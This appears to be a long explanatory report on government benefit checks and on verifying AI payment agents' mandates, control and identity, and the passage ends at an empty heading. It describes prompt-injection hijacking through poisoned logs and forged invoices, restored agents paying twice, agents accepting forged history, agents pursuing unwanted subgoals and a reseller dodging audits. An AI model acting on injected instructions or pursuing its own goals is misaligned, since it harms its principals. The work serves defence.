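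The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes the procedure. HMRC gave claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which matched them with airline passenger information and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC then opened an enquiry, stopped their payments immediately, and wrote to them asking for proof of residence within a month.

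Both departments knew that the flight data could not prove where anyone lived. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so a person who cancels at the last minute can look like someone who left and never came back. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The data covered only flights, so people who flew out and came home by ferry or train also seemed not to have returned. This error was especially likely for families in Northern Ireland, because many return through Ireland and cross a land border where nobody records them. HMRC later confirmed that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants it had investigated (90%) were eligible.

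In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff had guarded against these faults by searching payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK. This removed 527 of 4,183 matches before HMRC contacted anyone. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible.

Between August and October 2025 HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, and it had changed the procedure in three ways:

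- It moved the payroll check from the beginning of the process to the end. HMRC's chief executive told the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026) hearing that the aim was to streamline the process. The auditors heard a fuller explanation: the experienced staff were not available, and the check was too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them.
- It sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, a 14-page form with 73 questions. It had not tested the form on anyone.
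- The travel data went back five years instead of one. Nobody at HMRC had planned this or noticed it until the exercise was under way, and it made it more likely that HMRC would question a family about an absence before the child was born.

Staff made the first two changes at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment, and no single senior official was responsible for the exercise. HMRC expected to catch some eligible families but judged that the effect on them would be a small administrative burden. It measured how many ineligible claims it found and how much money it saved, but set no targets for how claimants fared. It recognised the problem in mid-October, mainly because of the calls it was receiving.

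HMRC then ran a simpler version of the payroll check on the families whose payments it had already stopped, and automatically restored payments to 5,327 of them. By April 2026 it had confirmed another 8,829 as eligible. These two groups made up 59% of the 23,794 suspensions. HMRC had judged 38% ineligible, and about 3% were unresolved. More than a fifth of the families had therefore lost their payments because HMRC postponed a check it already knew how to do.

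The payroll check explains only part of the gap between the pilot and the rollout. Excluding the 5,327 families, 49% of the remaining cases were ineligible, compared with 61% in the pilot. HMRC attributes this difference to another of its fixes, which let families confirm by phone that they lived in the UK without sending documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. Some of the 59% who were accepted may therefore have been ineligible, because HMRC was hurrying to reverse wrongful rejections.

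HMRC puts the gross savings from these enquiries at £60 million, against the £128 million it had expected in the first year. That is about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 ineligible claims. Child benefit for one child is about £1,400 a year, so the estimate must cover more than one year's payments. The estimate also excludes the cost of running and repairing the exercise, and any value for what some 14,000 eligible families went through. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation and had handled more than 22,500 phone calls.

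HMRC restarted in March 2026 with the payroll check back at the beginning and a month's notice before it stopped any payment. That September, its chief executive, Marks (2026), wrote to the Treasury Committee that almost half of the first 650 or so cases to close were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. HMRC had opened nearly 4,100 cases by then, so the proportion could still change considerably. Marks also expected to lower the long-term savings estimate of about £350 million.

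### How 1,000 ineligible families became 9,600

The exercise looked far worse in January 2026 than it does now. *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, listed 1,109 claimants as non-compliant and 5,637 enquiries as open. That left about 17,000 families whose payments HMRC had restored. By March the number of ineligible families had risen to about 9,600. The table compares the January figures with the revised ones Marks published in September.

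| Figures | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported in mid-January 2026 | about 17,000 | 1,109 | 5,637 |
| Revised, December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Revised, January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 |
| Revised, February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| Revised, July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

Part of the rise came from closing cases. Between December and February HMRC settled about 9,500 open enquiries, roughly nine in ten of them against the family. The rest came from correcting the records, which lowered the number of families reported as eligible in January by about 4,000. *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of Marks's letter of 13 March, explains that the earlier figures had wrongly included cases that HMRC assessed but never opened.

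The auditors state that HMRC ended the payments of people who did not respond, so silence did count as ineligibility. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports Marks's account of the enquiries still open in January. He said that the claimants had not answered letters, phone calls or other contacts, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country.

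It is not known how many of the 9,600 never replied. The National Audit Office gives no figure, and in a second written answer Tomlinson said that HMRC had no breakdown of the kinds of error and fraud among the people it found non-compliant. In the revised table, ineligible cases rose by 4,600 from January to February, as HMRC closed nearly all the enquiries that Marks had described as unanswered. This suggests a rough estimate of 4,600, almost half the final count. Some of these people may have replied before HMRC decided, and the cases it closed earlier may also include families who never replied.

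A family's failure to reply is stronger evidence of emigration here than it would usually be. Travel data had already flagged these families, and a family that has emigrated will probably not see a letter sent to its old address. HMRC had also stopped their payments, which gave families still in the UK a strong reason to get in touch. But a family might have moved within the country, or be too ill or frightened to answer a demand for bank statements and medical records. The Detail reports that about 14% of the ineligible findings in the pilot were overturned on appeal. In the first rollout, the number of families found ineligible had fallen by about 300 by July as HMRC reconsidered cases, but an eligible family that never appeals is still counted as a success for the checks.

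The same ambiguity would arise if a bank asked the joiner to reconfirm her agent's mandate and heard nothing. She might have died or lost interest, or the message might be in her spam folder. If the bank counted every unanswered request as an unauthorised agent caught, worse messages would make its check look more accurate.

### Who drops out at a routine renewal

Many benefits require everyone to renew, whether or not anything looks wrong. Officials can rarely tell how many of the people whose benefits lapse were still entitled to them. *Program Recertification Costs* (2021), by Tatiana Homonoff and Jason Somerville, answers part of this question for San Francisco recipients of SNAP, the main US food assistance programme.

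Households there have to renew periodically by attending an interview and supplying documents by the end of the month. The agency assigned interview dates more or less at random, so some households had theirs early in the month and others only days before the deadline. Those with late dates had less time to rearrange a missed appointment or find a missing payslip. A random date cannot affect whether a household is poor enough to qualify, so any extra failures in the late group must come from the procedure.

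Households with late interviews were clearly less likely to renew. Homonoff and Somerville found no sign that those who dropped out for this reason needed the help less than others. Many households that failed to renew were back on the programme within months, which required showing that they qualified. These results count against defending tedious paperwork on the ground that only people who really need a benefit will bother with it. So does evidence from Jharkhand, where the households that lost their rations were poorer than average.

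HMRC had considered asking every family to reconfirm from time to time, but judged that targeted enquiries would bother far fewer people. The figures partly support that judgment. HMRC's flawed exercise stopped payments to about 14,000 eligible families. If all 6.9 million families had to renew and only 1% failed to do so while still eligible, 69,000 would lose their payments.

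## Stating what the agent's check must prove

When the joiner's bank accepts a payment request from her agent, it relies on three claims about that moment:

- The agent is authorized. The joiner's mandate covers this payment and has not expired, she has not withdrawn it, and she still has the power to give it.
- The agent is controlled. The instructions it is following come from her, or from someone she appointed to instruct it.
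- The agent is not impersonated. The program presenting the credential is the agent to which the bank issued it.

Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true. If the mandate ran out yesterday and the agent is still paying the timber merchant, only the first is false. If a forged invoice leads the agent to make a payment that the mandate allows, only the second is false. The third is harder to isolate, because a thief who copies a token usually makes the second false too. But only the third is false if the joiner switches to a better program and pastes her old agent's token into it. The new program follows her instructions and pays bills that her mandate covers, but the bank never issued it a credential.

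That becomes a problem when there is a dispute about who acted, and NIST objects to giving an agent one's own password for the same reason. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. A relying party cannot tell agents apart by a key they share.

A bank that records a single result, "verified", also loses the information it needs to fix a problem. The joiner can fix a lapsed mandate by renewing it, but renewing a hijacked agent's mandate would make the problem worse.

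### A loyal agent whose mandate has lapsed

A lapsed mandate is the easiest failure to detect, provided the bank looks up the mandate instead of relying on the token alone. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tests both approaches on agents that recover from a failed step by finding another route. The researchers scripted 112 operations that rested on outdated authority, such as authority that had been revoked or narrowed. A static check rejected none of them. A live check, which looked up the authority again before each sensitive operation, rejected all 112. It also let the agent recover in all 16 trials where the authority was still valid, and in 16 more once the agent had refreshed stale information.

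These were scripted tests on local systems, so they show that the logic works but not how it would perform across many banks. In one test, the software could not reach the authorization service. Refusing is the cautious response, but in a real outage many of the mandates would still be in force, and refusals under those mandates would be wrongful rejections.

A live lookup can also enforce a record that is broader than what the principal agreed to. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines how agents store a user's approvals for later use. One implementation stores the permission for an approved command under only its first word, "chmod" (which changes who may use a file), even though the user may have meant to approve the change for only one file.

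The person who gave the mandate may also have lost the power to give it. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the vendor ChainIT, points out that an agent can produce a valid signature after its sponsor's authority has changed. This matters more for companies than for the joiner, because a departing finance director may have set up a dozen agents.

### A hijacked agent with a valid key

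*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of agents on supercomputers, gives an example of hijacking in which the user's account permits every action. A user asks an agent to find out why a job failed in project A. A poisoned log file leads the agent to read project B's files, which the user can also access. The computer's records may show only a permitted user acting within their access rights.

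It is debatable whether this is a separate kind of failure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats prompt injection as a way round authorization and, like SpruceID, favours limiting what a successful injection can achieve. If the joiner's mandate listed each supplier's account number, an invoice with a new number would fail the first claim, and the bank would not need to judge who was instructing the agent. But a forged reminder could still persuade the agent to pay a listed supplier twice. A narrower mandate therefore turns some, but not all, failures of control into failures of authorization, which are much easier to detect. The list would also prevent the agent from paying a new supplier until the joiner amended it.

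For the remaining cases the bank can only make an estimate. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that it is misleading to call intent "verified", because nobody has a formal definition of a user's intent and so there is no correct answer to mark a check against. The paper recommends a pass or fail for whether an action followed the rules, and a separately labelled estimate of whether it matched what the user wanted. Control is narrower than intent, because it concerns only where the instructions came from. But the bank cannot see the joiner's messages or the invoices her agent has read, so it should treat its conclusion about control as an estimate too.

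An agent can also go wrong without anyone hijacking it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that agents develop subgoals of their own and sometimes pursue ends that neither their makers nor their users wanted. Such an agent has received instructions only from its principal, so it meets the definition of control, but it isn't doing what she asked. Tracing the source of its instructions would not reveal the problem, so a bank would have to look at what the agent does.

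### An agent with a new model or new code

The third claim assumes everyone knows what "the agent" is. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish between the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running process, and the permission a principal has delegated. A credential might refer to any of these. Booth and colleagues ask in their concept paper whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for only one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware or software.

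Suppose the maker of the joiner's agent replaces the underlying model overnight. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, would still count it as the same agent, because they define a persistent agent by its identity record, memory, code and tools, and treat the model and the server as replaceable. When they moved a working agent from Codex to Claude, its identity, memory, code version and task records survived, but they don't claim that it behaved the same way afterwards. *SoulAuth* (2026) describes an identity system for long-lived agents that can likewise record that one identity continued through a move, but not whether the agent's behaviour stayed the same. This matters to a bank because the new model may be easier to fool with a forged invoice.

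*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. Its certificate names the model version and contains a digital fingerprint of the agent's tools, and the agent loses access if its tools no longer match. If a bank applied the same rule to models, a model update would lock out every customer's agent at the same time. With 10,000 agents and one update a month, the bank would have to reissue 120,000 credentials a year, nearly all of them to honest customers.

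If the joiner approved a service from a named maker, the updated agent is the same agent under the same mandate, though the bank should give less weight to its past good behaviour. If she approved a particular tested version, the updated agent needs a new approval. The bank should establish which she means when it issues the credential, because it will not be able to tell from the token alone.

Neither rule helps if the replacement is secret. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) considers a remote service that advertises one model but runs another, where the customer cannot inspect the model. It proposes a test that compares the agent's behaviour with the known behaviour of registered models. The test can return "unknown" when the evidence does not adequately support any registered model, but that result does not identify the model that is running.

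The same question comes up more often with an agent that changes its own code. *Governable Individuals* (2026), which covers embodied agents such as robots that keep learning, points out that ordinary delegation fixes an agent's permissions when they are granted, so a newly learned ability never triggers a new approval. Under the tool-fingerprint scheme, a new tool would end the agent's access, but new memories would not. The joiner would not have to approve her agent again whenever it learned a supplier's name. However, a false instruction in the agent's memory would also leave the fingerprint unchanged.

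### Copies and backups

An exact copy running elsewhere has the same code and memory as the original, and the same key if the copier took it. Zhao and Zhao note that both copies would carry the same identifier, so a verifier cannot use it to tell which one may act. Their procedure stops the original before the successor starts, but it does not cover a malicious copy that has working credentials.

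Protected hardware makes copying harder but not impossible. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 applications built on Intel's SGX, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, and found 14 vulnerable to cloning. SGX cannot tell apart two copies of the same program on one machine. Three of the 14 were vulnerable despite having a defence against old data being restored.

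A copy of an agent can be an attack, but a busy service may also run the same agent configuration thousands of times at once, so a rule against all copies would shut out many legitimate users.

An agent restored from a backup forgets what it has done since that backup was made. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank. After the agent made a payment, the researchers restored it to a state saved before the payment. It then paid again under a new reference number, and the bank accepted this as a new transaction. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Restored agents also reused a single-use approval in both attempts when the server checked only the approval's signature. A server that kept a list of used approvals refused the reused ones every time.

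The trials were few, but the explanation is simple and the researchers found reports of related faults in 12 agent frameworks. The restored agent is genuine and nobody has hijacked it. But it has already used its authority for that payment, so that authority no longer exists and the first claim is false. The record of used approvals must therefore be kept outside the agent, where a restore cannot erase it. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that applies a similar rule to copies. A copy started from a saved state loses any permission that has since been revoked, has expired, or allowed only limited use.

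### One allowance for a whole lineage

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) deals with replacement, copying and restoring together. It proposes that all of an agent's successors share the allowance the principal originally granted. In the paper's example, an agent may spend 100 units and produces two successors, each with harmless changes to its code. If a bank approves each successor separately and gives it the original permission, the two can spend 200 units between them, although nobody decided to raise the limit.

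Zhu and Wang prevent this with a ledger that the agents cannot alter. It applies four rules:

- When a new version replaces an old one, the ledger retires the old version and activates the new one in a single step, so the two can never spend at the same time.
- When an agent splits into copies, the ledger retires the original and divides its unspent allowance among them.
- When someone restores an earlier version, the ledger treats it as a new successor with a new serial number. It receives no more than the version it replaces had left, and used approvals stay used.
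- When the principal revokes an ancestor, every descendant fails at its next request, even if it was offline at the time.

Let *B* be the original grant, *C* the total that all versions have spent so far, and *bᵢ* the amount that active version *i* may still spend. The ledger ensures that *C* + Σ*bᵢ* ≤ *B*. Suppose the first agent spends 40 of its 100 units and then splits into two copies, one with 35 units and the other with 25. The first copy spends 10, and its maker then replaces it with an older version that receives at most 25. The lineage has spent 50 units and can spend at most 50 more. Only a new grant, independent of the agent and its proposer, can start a fresh allowance. No version can approve its own successor.

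The bank therefore no longer has to decide whether a successor is really the same agent before it can limit the damage. A secret copy that used the original's key would draw on the same balance, so it could steal what was left but no more. The joiner's mandate would need a limit on total spending as well as its €2,000 limit per invoice, because a limit per payment does not restrict the number of payments.

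Zhu and Wang prove these properties under ten assumptions. The most demanding are that every relevant action passes through the ledger's check and that the ledger knows every successor. A single bank could meet both for payments from its own accounts, but an agent with accounts at three banks would need a shared ledger or three separate allowances. The prototype handled 32 test cases consistently through two interfaces, but it does not authenticate callers, so a bank would have to add authentication. The ledger also does not stop a hijacked agent from spending its allowance.

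The scheme would also inconvenience honest users. The prototype gives each kind of permission to only one copy, so a firm could not have two copies paying invoices in a busy month, although the general theory allows for counted shares. The old version also cannot make payments while its replacement is pending.

### An agent that passes its task to another

The joiner's agent might hand an invoice to a specialist agent that checks tax codes and then makes the payment. If the second agent presents the first one's token, the third claim is false even if both agents are loyal. The second agent should have its own credential, with limits no wider than the first agent's. It is authorized only if the joiner's mandate allowed her agent to pass work on. If a bank refuses delegated payments whenever the mandate doesn't mention delegation, it will stop some fraud but also block honest agents that routinely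 use helpers.

Control now depends on every agent in the chain. If someone hijacks the first agent, the second can follow the first's instructions faithfully and still be working for the hijacker. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires each step's authority to be cryptographically traceable to a human's grant. This requirement would expose an agent with no grant behind it, but not a hijacked agent with a real one. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed system that could prove, at the third or fourth step, which person had authorized which agent to do what.

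### What each kind of evidence can show

The ratings in this table follow from how each kind of evidence works and are not measured error rates.

| Evidence | Mandate still in force | Instructions come from the principal | Same agent that received the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key: the agent signs a fresh challenge | None | None | Strong, unless a copy has the key too |
| Hardware report: a signed statement of what software is running | None | Weak: approved software can still obey a forged invoice | Strong for the software version; may not separate copies on one machine |
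| Principal's confirmation | Strong, if she sees the current terms and can still grant them | Moderate: she may spot payments she never wanted | Weak: she rarely knows which program is connected |
| Behaviour | Weak: a loyal agent behaves the same after its mandate lapses | Moderate: a careful hijacker stays within old habits | Weak to moderate: can suggest that someone changed the model |
| Outside records, such as revocation lists, death registers and ledgers of used approvals | Strong for events that someone has recorded | Weak | Moderate: can expose a retired version or a reused approval |

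Nothing in the table gives strong evidence for the second claim. A bank that combines a key, a hardware report and a revocation list can have good evidence for the first and third claims but still know very little about the second. Asking the joiner about recent payments adds some evidence, but only about payments she remembers and understands.

Two pieces of evidence can also share a weakness. If the agent can read and answer the joiner's email, a confirmation sent by email may come from the agent. The bank would then record strong evidence of her consent even though both pieces came from the agent.

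### Where the pension comparison holds and where it breaks

All three claims have counterparts in a pension scheme, which must establish that the pension is still due, that the pensioner controls the money, and that the person who answers is the pensioner. Life certificates test the first and third but largely ignore the second, and a bank that checks only keys and expiry dates leaves the same gap.

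A pensioner has one body and keeps the same fingerprint for life, but every component of an agent can change, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, and someone can copy most of them. A pensioner's death is also permanent, so a scheme that has correctly recorded it never has to consider whether she might return. An agent can return as an old copy that has no record of what the agent did after the copy was made. A bank therefore needs to keep its records of revoked and used permissions for as long as an old copy could still present one that looks valid.

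A yearly trip to an office is a burden for a frail pensioner, but a bank could test an agent's key every ten seconds for almost nothing. That would be about 3.2 million tests a year, and even one false alarm in a million would stop each honest agent about three times a year. More importantly, these tests cover only the key and the mandate record, and the joiner herself can't answer a question every ten seconds.

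A pension is normally due for as long as the pensioner lives, whatever she wants, so a vaccination record can be enough to keep it going. The agent's mandate depends on the joiner being alive and still wanting it. A vaccination record would show the bank that she was alive, but not that she still wanted the agent to pay her bills. If she incorporated her firm, the company would have no body to scan and no death certificate, so the bank would have to find out who could now represent it.

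## Proving that the agent is not an impostor

When a program asks the joiner's bank for a payment, cryptography can give the bank good evidence that the program is the one it issued a credential to. The strength of that evidence depends on what the agent must present. Even the strongest evidence does not show that the agent is following the joiner's instructions.

### What a thief would have to steal

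Anyone who has a copy of an agent's bearer token can impersonate the agent. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for agent credentials, describes a 2025 incident in which malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers. It also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. Asking for a bearer token again every day doesn't help, because a thief with a copy passes every check.

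A token bound to a private key is harder to misuse. The agent creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the bank, which writes a fingerprint of it into the token. When the agent later requests a payment, the bank sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The agent signs the challenge and the details of its request, and the bank checks the signature with the public key. A recording of an earlier answer is useless because the number changes each time. The challenge is optional in DPoP, the OAuth extension that binds tokens this way, so a bank that wants one has to ask for it.

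An impostor now needs the private key as well as the token. This makes a token leaked through a log much harder to misuse, but it helps little if the key and token are in files on the same computer, because malware can copy both. The signature shows that the sender could use the key, but it doesn't rule out that other programs can use it too.

Secure hardware removes the need for a key file. A chip in the computer, such as the Trusted Platform Module in many laptops, creates the private key and signs with it but never releases it. A certificate from the chip's maker lets the bank confirm that the key is in the chip. A thief who copies the whole disk still cannot sign anything without using the joiner's own machine. That may be possible, since Ganesan concedes that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature. The bank also cannot tell what software the agent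 is running. Because the key cannot leave the laptop, if the laptop breaks, the joiner's agent is locked out until she enrols it again.

Remote attestation adds evidence about the software the agent is running. As the machine loads the agent's program, the hardware computes a measurement, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. The bank sends a challenge, and the hardware signs the measurement together with the challenge. The bank, or a verifier it trusts, then checks the measurement against a list of approved versions. Some cloud systems release the agent's private key only if the measurement matches. An impostor would have to run approved software on genuine hardware and also gain use of the joiner's credential, break the hardware, or corrupt the list.

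The measurement describes the code as it was when loaded, so an agent that has since read a forged invoice has the same measurement as one that hasn't. The measurement's signature is fresh, but the measurement itself may be months old if nobody has restarted the program. Many agents also query a model on another company's servers, and the measurement does not cover that model.

### The Agent Authenticator, step by step

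Ganesan's design combines all of these protections except the bearer token. It starts from passkeys, the key pairs that many people now use instead of passwords. A phone or laptop keeps a separate key for each site, and the browser, not the user, determines which site each key can be used on. An agent cannot use a passkey by itself, because a person must make a gesture each time.

The design therefore gives the keys to a separate program, the authenticator, and treats the agent as untrusted. The software that launches the agent reads each site's address from the live connection, so the agent cannot misstate which site it is talking to. The authenticator also reports how well the hardware protects the keys, on a scale of four levels:

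- Level 3: the keys and the agent's code are both in an isolated part of the processor, and the hardware has measured the software.
- Level 2: the keys are in a secure chip, but nothing isolates the rest of the computer.
- Level 1: the keys are in the operating system's own store, or the agent has only an identity from its cloud provider.
- Level 0: the keys are in ordinary software.

A bank could then require level 2 for payments without having to understand every manufacturer's reports. Ganesan expects agents on ordinary laptops to reach level 2 at best, so a bank that required level 3 would refuse them all.

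To register the joiner's agent, the bank sends a random number. The authenticator creates a key pair for use only at that bank and produces an attestation tied to the number. It then shows the joiner a draft mandate in plain language, on her phone if the agent runs elsewhere, and she signs it with her own passkey. The bank checks the attestation, her signature and the mandate, then stores the agent's public key as a credential separate from hers, so she can cancel the agent without locking herself out.

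At each sign-in, the bank sends a new challenge. The authenticator checks that the mandate covers the payment, then signs the challenge along with the bank's address, the payment, a fingerprint of the mandate, the protection level and a counter. If the mandate requires approval for this kind of payment, the joiner's phone shows her the payment and she signs it with her passkey. Her approval covers only that payment, and nobody can reuse it. The bank verifies all this and issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key.

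The counter has to rise with every request. If it doesn't, the bank assumes that someone has cloned the agent and revokes the credential. The bank could also revoke the credential of an agent that hasn't been cloned, since two requests sent a moment apart may arrive in the wrong order.

If the mandate lets the agent delegate a task, the second agent gets its own attested key and a mandate that cannot cover more services, permit more actions, last longer or accept weaker hardware than the first. The joiner's agent could let a specialist agent pay one timber invoice by Friday. An agent that moves from her laptop to the cloud likewise receives a new credential under a narrower mandate instead of a copy of the old key.

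Re-attestation matters most for a recurring check, but it gets very little attention. Ganesan lists a failed re-attestation among the reasons for revoking a credential, but does not say how often re-attestation should happen or what should trigger it. This omission hardly matters in the cloud, where a credential lasts for one task and the next task requires a new attestation. On a laptop, the credential can last as long as the mandate. Each sign-in restates the protection level, but the evidence for that level could date from the day of registration. For a one-year mandate, the bank would therefore have to set its own re-attestation schedule.

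The authenticator also keeps a signed record of every action it approves or refuses. The agent has no part in writing this record, because an agent's account of what it has done, or of what somebody told it to do, is poor evidence. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which three widely used coding agents all accepted a forged entry in their own saved history as a message from the user.

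The passkeys, secure chips and bound tokens in the design all exist, but Ganesan has not built the whole system and reports no measurements of its speed, usability or security. From reading reports of five real incidents, Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three and contained the other two. Ganesan also assumes that no attacker has administrator rights on the joiner's computer.

### Signed requests from agents a site has never met

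When the joiner's agent visits a timber merchant's website to compare prices, the site has no account for her and has never registered the agent. The site has traditionally had two clues to the agent's identity, the name the program gives and the network address it comes from. Anyone can fake the name. The large AI companies publish lists of their addresses, but a small developer who rents space on a shared cloud may have none of its own to list.

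Web Bot Auth, a protocol that the Internet Engineering Task Force is drafting, replaces these clues with a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure:

1. The company that runs the agent publishes its public keys at an address on its own website.
2. The agent adds that address to each request, with an expiry time and a signature that covers at least the name of the site it is visiting.
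3. The site fetches the keys, keeps a copy for later requests, and checks the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone with one of the published keys signed the message. As Meunier and Major state, it does not prove that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorized the request. The signature usually identifies a company, so the agents of thousands of customers may sign with the same key. The draft advises against keys that identify individual people, to protect their privacy. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has worked on the problem of telling these customers apart. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a hashed user ID now lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent.

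The minimum signature is also too weak for payments. If it covers only the site's name, anyone who captures it can reuse it for a different request to the same site until it expires, and the draft recommends a lifetime of up to 24 hours. A bank would have to insist that the signature also cover the payment details and a one-time number, which the protocol allows but does not require.

Adoption is at an early stage. Google added instructions for checking signatures on 4 May, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that its agent signs only some requests and advises sites to keep checking addresses. Meta began signing some requests around 12 October without announcing it, Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, a vendor's guide, says that OpenAI signs its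 agent traffic and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore signs by default, but calls the protocol niche on the open web.

Some agents will not sign at all because they work inside the customer's own browser. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, that a site may see only an ordinary logged-in customer. Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, and a site that treated it as a sign of fraud would turn away most of its visitors.

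### How much traffic lies about its name

Estimates of false traffic vary. HUMAN Security, a company that sells protection against bots, studied traffic using the names of 16 AI crawlers and scrapers for two weeks and found that 5.7% of it was false. DataDome, which sells similar protection, found a lower rate in February 2026. In its data, PerplexityBot had the highest share of false requests, at nearly 2.4%, and Meta's crawler had the largest number, at 16.4 million.

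At the other extreme, Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My ‘AI Assistant’ Traffic Was Fake* reports Duane Forrester's check of two weeks of visits to his new website. Of 33 requests that named a live AI assistant, 27 came from outside the assistants' published addresses. Of 799 that claimed to be Google's crawler, 692 came from outside Google's. Forrester warns against generalising from so few visits. The gap probably arises because fraudulent scanners try every site they can find, while genuine assistants rarely visit an unknown one, so impostors make up more of the traffic on sites with few real visits. None of these figures covers agents that log in and make payments, so they are a poor guide to how often the joiner's bank would meet an impostor.

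Sites already turn away many visitors because of the name they give. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from 4,705 popular sites using programs that differed only in the name they gave. They repeated the request as an ordinary Chrome browser to separate deliberate refusals from chance failures.

| Name the program gave | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
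| Chrome, repeated | 0.2% |
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% |

Chen and colleagues' program was not ChatGPT, so a site that refused it under that name had correctly rejected an impostor. They nevertheless treat these refusals as the harm an honest agent suffers when it cannot prove its name. The research bot is better evidence of wrongful rejection because it did not use anyone else's name, though some of the sites that refused it may simply not want bots.

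The researchers also sent Anthropic's genuine fetcher to 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. It retrieved 77% of the pages. It declined to fetch another 14%, for instance because of a site's published rules, and the sites blocked only 2%. Good proof of identity therefore seems to spare genuine agents most of these refusals. The proof here was Anthropic's network address, not a signature, so the study supports signing only indirectly. The case for signatures is that small developers could use them too.

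Without such proof, even an honest developer has a reason to lie about what an agent is. When the same program called itself Chrome, 61% of the refusals it had met under AI names disappeared. A site that blocks declared agents but admits anything that claims to be a browser encourages developers to hide their agents, which makes them harder to check.

### Which model is behind the service

A signature can show which company sent a request, but not which model produced it. The maker of the joiner's agent might buy access to an expensive model through a reseller who secretly substitutes a cheaper one, which may be easier to fool.

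*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model is genuine by asking obscure factual questions, mostly about numbers. Every good model knows common facts, and no model answers extremely obscure questions consistently. The useful questions are those in between, to which one model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models answer differently. The tester collects a few hundred of these using the genuine model, then repeats them to measure how often its answers change. From this the tester calculates *p₀*, a cautious upper estimate of that rate.

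The tester then puts the same *n* questions to the suspect service and counts the disagreements, *k*. The test flags a different model if a service with a disagreement rate of *p₀* would have less than a 5% chance of producing at least *k* disagreements. For example, with 200 questions and a *p₀* of 5%, the expected number of disagreements is at most 10, and the test flags a different model at 16 or more.

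The test covered 16 commercial models and detected all 155 substitutions that a seller might profit from. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine models, or in 28 more in September 2026. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions. Some older tests did much worse. When the researchers changed the instructions and settings around the model, as honest services often do, one older test wrongly flagged the genuine model in 29 of 30 trials, while Fang and colleagues' test raised no false alarms.

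Although there were no alarms in 44 trials, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. Even at a rate of 1%, a monthly test would wrongly flag about 11% of honest services within a year, so a single alarm should lead to a second test rather than a suspension.

Fang and colleagues audited 28 services from six resellers and flagged seven, six of which were selling Claude models. They describe the flags as grounds for further investigation, because the answers show that a service differs from the original but not why. The test is less sensitive to partial substitution. In simulations with two rounds of questions, it reached 95% detection only once a cheap substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models.

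A seller who recognises the questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Fang and colleagues make their questions look ordinary and renew them, but they offer no guarantee against this. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also uses natural-looking questions, each only once. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) considers tests based only on a model's answers or style too weak against realistic substitution, and proposes a trusted auditor who holds secret material for recognising the right model. That would help, but the bank would then have to trust the auditor.

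The bank also usually cannot question the model, because it sees payment requests, not conversations. The agent's maker could run the test and send the bank a signed result, but the maker might be the one making the substitution.

### Fraud against the check itself

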